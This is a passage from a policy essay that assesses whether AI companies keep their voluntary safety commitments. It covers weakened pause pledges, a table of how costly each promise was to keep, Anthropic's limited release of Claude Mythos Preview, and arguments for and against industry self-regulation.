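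The finding about pause pledges is stronger than the grades because anyone can compare the old and new texts, and Zhu's comparisons support it. But it only shows how companies' promises have changed, and a company can weaken a pledge without ever having broken it. The index also found that five developers, including the four that weakened their pledges, had published fuller frameworks. It covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's partial pause that August.

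### Whether companies keep only the cheap promises

Gallagher sees a pattern in the Midas Project's cases, where companies seem to put shipping a model ahead of a safety commitment when the two conflict. If so, companies can be expected to keep the promises that don't interfere with releases and break or abandon the ones that do.

A fair test has to estimate how burdensome a promise is to keep without considering whether the developer kept it. Otherwise, anyone could call a broken promise burdensome after the fact, and no case would count against the hypothesis. The estimates below are rough, and the cases are not a random sample.

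| Promise | Likely cost of keeping it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on child safety work | Low: a survey or a web page | All eleven signatories reported |
| Mark AI-generated images | Fairly low: the methods exist | Large signatories mostly kept it |
| Publish a safety framework | Fairly low: staff time | Six of twenty signatories did not |
| Report on Gemini 2.5 Pro at release | Low: Google said it had run the tests | 22 days late |
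| Give 20% of compute to Superalignment | High: chips that products could use | Serious shortfall likely |
| Pause if safeguards fall behind (Anthropic) | Very high: possibly years of delay | Withdrawn before it applied |
| Halt development at Critical (OpenAI) | Very high: delays to the leading model | Probably kept only in part |

No company clearly kept in full any promise that required substantial resources, which fits the hypothesis fairly well. The hypothesis doesn't fit the fact that several companies also failed to publish documents that would have taken little effort to write.

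The consequences of breaking a promise probably matter as well. The six Seoul signatories without a framework faced no known penalty, so even a small burden may have been enough to put them off. A company that refused to answer a survey about child abuse, on the other hand, would have had to explain an awkward refusal. This explanation fits more of the cases, but it is harder to test, because outsiders have to estimate both the burden of keeping a promise and the consequences of breaking it. Even how difficult it is to publish a report is uncertain. It takes little work if the tests are finished, but an alarming result could force a company to delay a launch.

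Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is evidence that developers sometimes make real sacrifices for safety. In April 2026, Anthropic limited the model to selected organisations instead of selling it to everyone. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser. It could also write working attacks without human guidance, and some runs cost less than $50. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a related model with more safeguards, to the public.

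For about two months, Anthropic gave up general sales of its most capable model in a highly competitive market. Nobody outside the company knows how much revenue this cost. The restriction also gave defenders time to fix flaws, reduced the risk that Anthropic would be blamed for a disaster, and drew attention to how powerful the model was. It was still costly, as was OpenAI's decision in August to delay its largest training run.

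The restriction is weaker evidence of whether companies keep burdensome promises, because Anthropic does not seem to have had any obligation to impose it. Its remaining pledge to delay covers models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, not models that are good at hacking. A company may be willing to hold back when it judges a danger to be real, yet unwilling to commit to doing so in advance.

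The leading developers' recent statements about a pause fit that description. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But each would stop only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, also stopped on verifiable terms. That condition may be sensible, but it means the statements require nothing of the developers until those rivals agree.

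### Has self-regulation failed?

In Gallagher's summary, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in 2024 that the investors and compute providers who fund billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. On their account, even a company that starts out caring mainly about safety has to behave like any other profit-seeking company to stay at the frontier. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge nineteen months later, much as they had expected. The Mythos restriction does not fit the strongest form of their argument as well, because Anthropic gave up sales without losing its place at the frontier. The evidence better fits a more modest claim, that commitments give way when they threaten a company's position in the race.

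The Midas Project goes further, with Gallagher arguing that rules developers write for themselves "will converge on the weakest rules". The four weakened pause pledges support this claim. OpenAI's more definite rules of November 2026 are evidence against it, although OpenAI wrote them after a serious incident and while regulators were investigating.

Gallagher prefers the model used in financial accounting, where a specialist non-profit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules for American companies and a federal regulator oversees it. Under such a system, AI companies could no longer write the standards that auditors use to judge them. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, also wants more than voluntary restraint, to ensure that AI companies make decisions in the public interest.

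Dean Ball, the policy analyst who defends SB 53's open-ended approach, worries more about bad rules that are hard to remove. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Ball favours technical defences and private governance over heavy regulation that could lock in poor outcomes. Ball does want companies to disclose their safety plans, and on a Lawfare podcast he called such transparency "just a good idea in general for the industry". He may have a stake in the debate, because his biography now describes him as Head of Strategic Futures at OpenAI (Buteau, *Lessons from Dean W. Ball*), but he held similar views when he worked at think tanks.

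The speed of change supports Ball. A law that fixed detailed hacking tests in April 2025 might have been useless by the time OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. In September 2026, Semafor made a similar objection to a new California law on "Independent Verification Organizations", which can test frontier models before release. It argued that such laws go out of date almost immediately, and that checking the largest models now takes other AI models and a great deal of money. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 worth of AI, which OpenAI paid for. Outside verification is therefore possible, but an evaluator that depends on the developer's money is not fully independent.

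However, a law can be flexible without leaving the standards to the companies. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, proposes that any federal law let an agency adjust which developers it covers and what their frameworks must include. Ball's approach also depends on someone enforcing the rules that companies write for themselves. Eleven months without a known lawsuit under SB 53 is too short to show that the approach has failed, but so far the law has added little visible pressure.

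A third view is that voluntary promises were a useful first stage. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, took this position in October 2023 in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, but he thought even early ones like Anthropic's reduced risk, because they made protective measures more urgent and made a pause more likely if those measures came too late. Anthropic has since removed much of the second benefit by dropping its pledge. The first has lasted better, if Karnofsky is right that the policy pushed staff to build stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse.

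Several people told Transformer in 2024 that voluntary commitments were faster and more flexible than legislation, and gave policymakers prototypes of possible rules. Legislators in California and New York later built laws around the companies' frameworks, and several states have used broken promises as evidence against OpenAI, both of which would have been harder without the commitments.

Still, the promises may also have delayed regulation by making it seem less urgent, though nobody can observe what governments would have done without them. The laws built on the promises have the same gaps. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer that "eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth". Two years later, the White House obtained a promise of outside audits from six companies, but it was also voluntary. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono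 (2026) welcomed that autumn's voluntary framework as a step towards a standard for self-regulation, while the framework's critics had hoped the stage of self-regulation was over.
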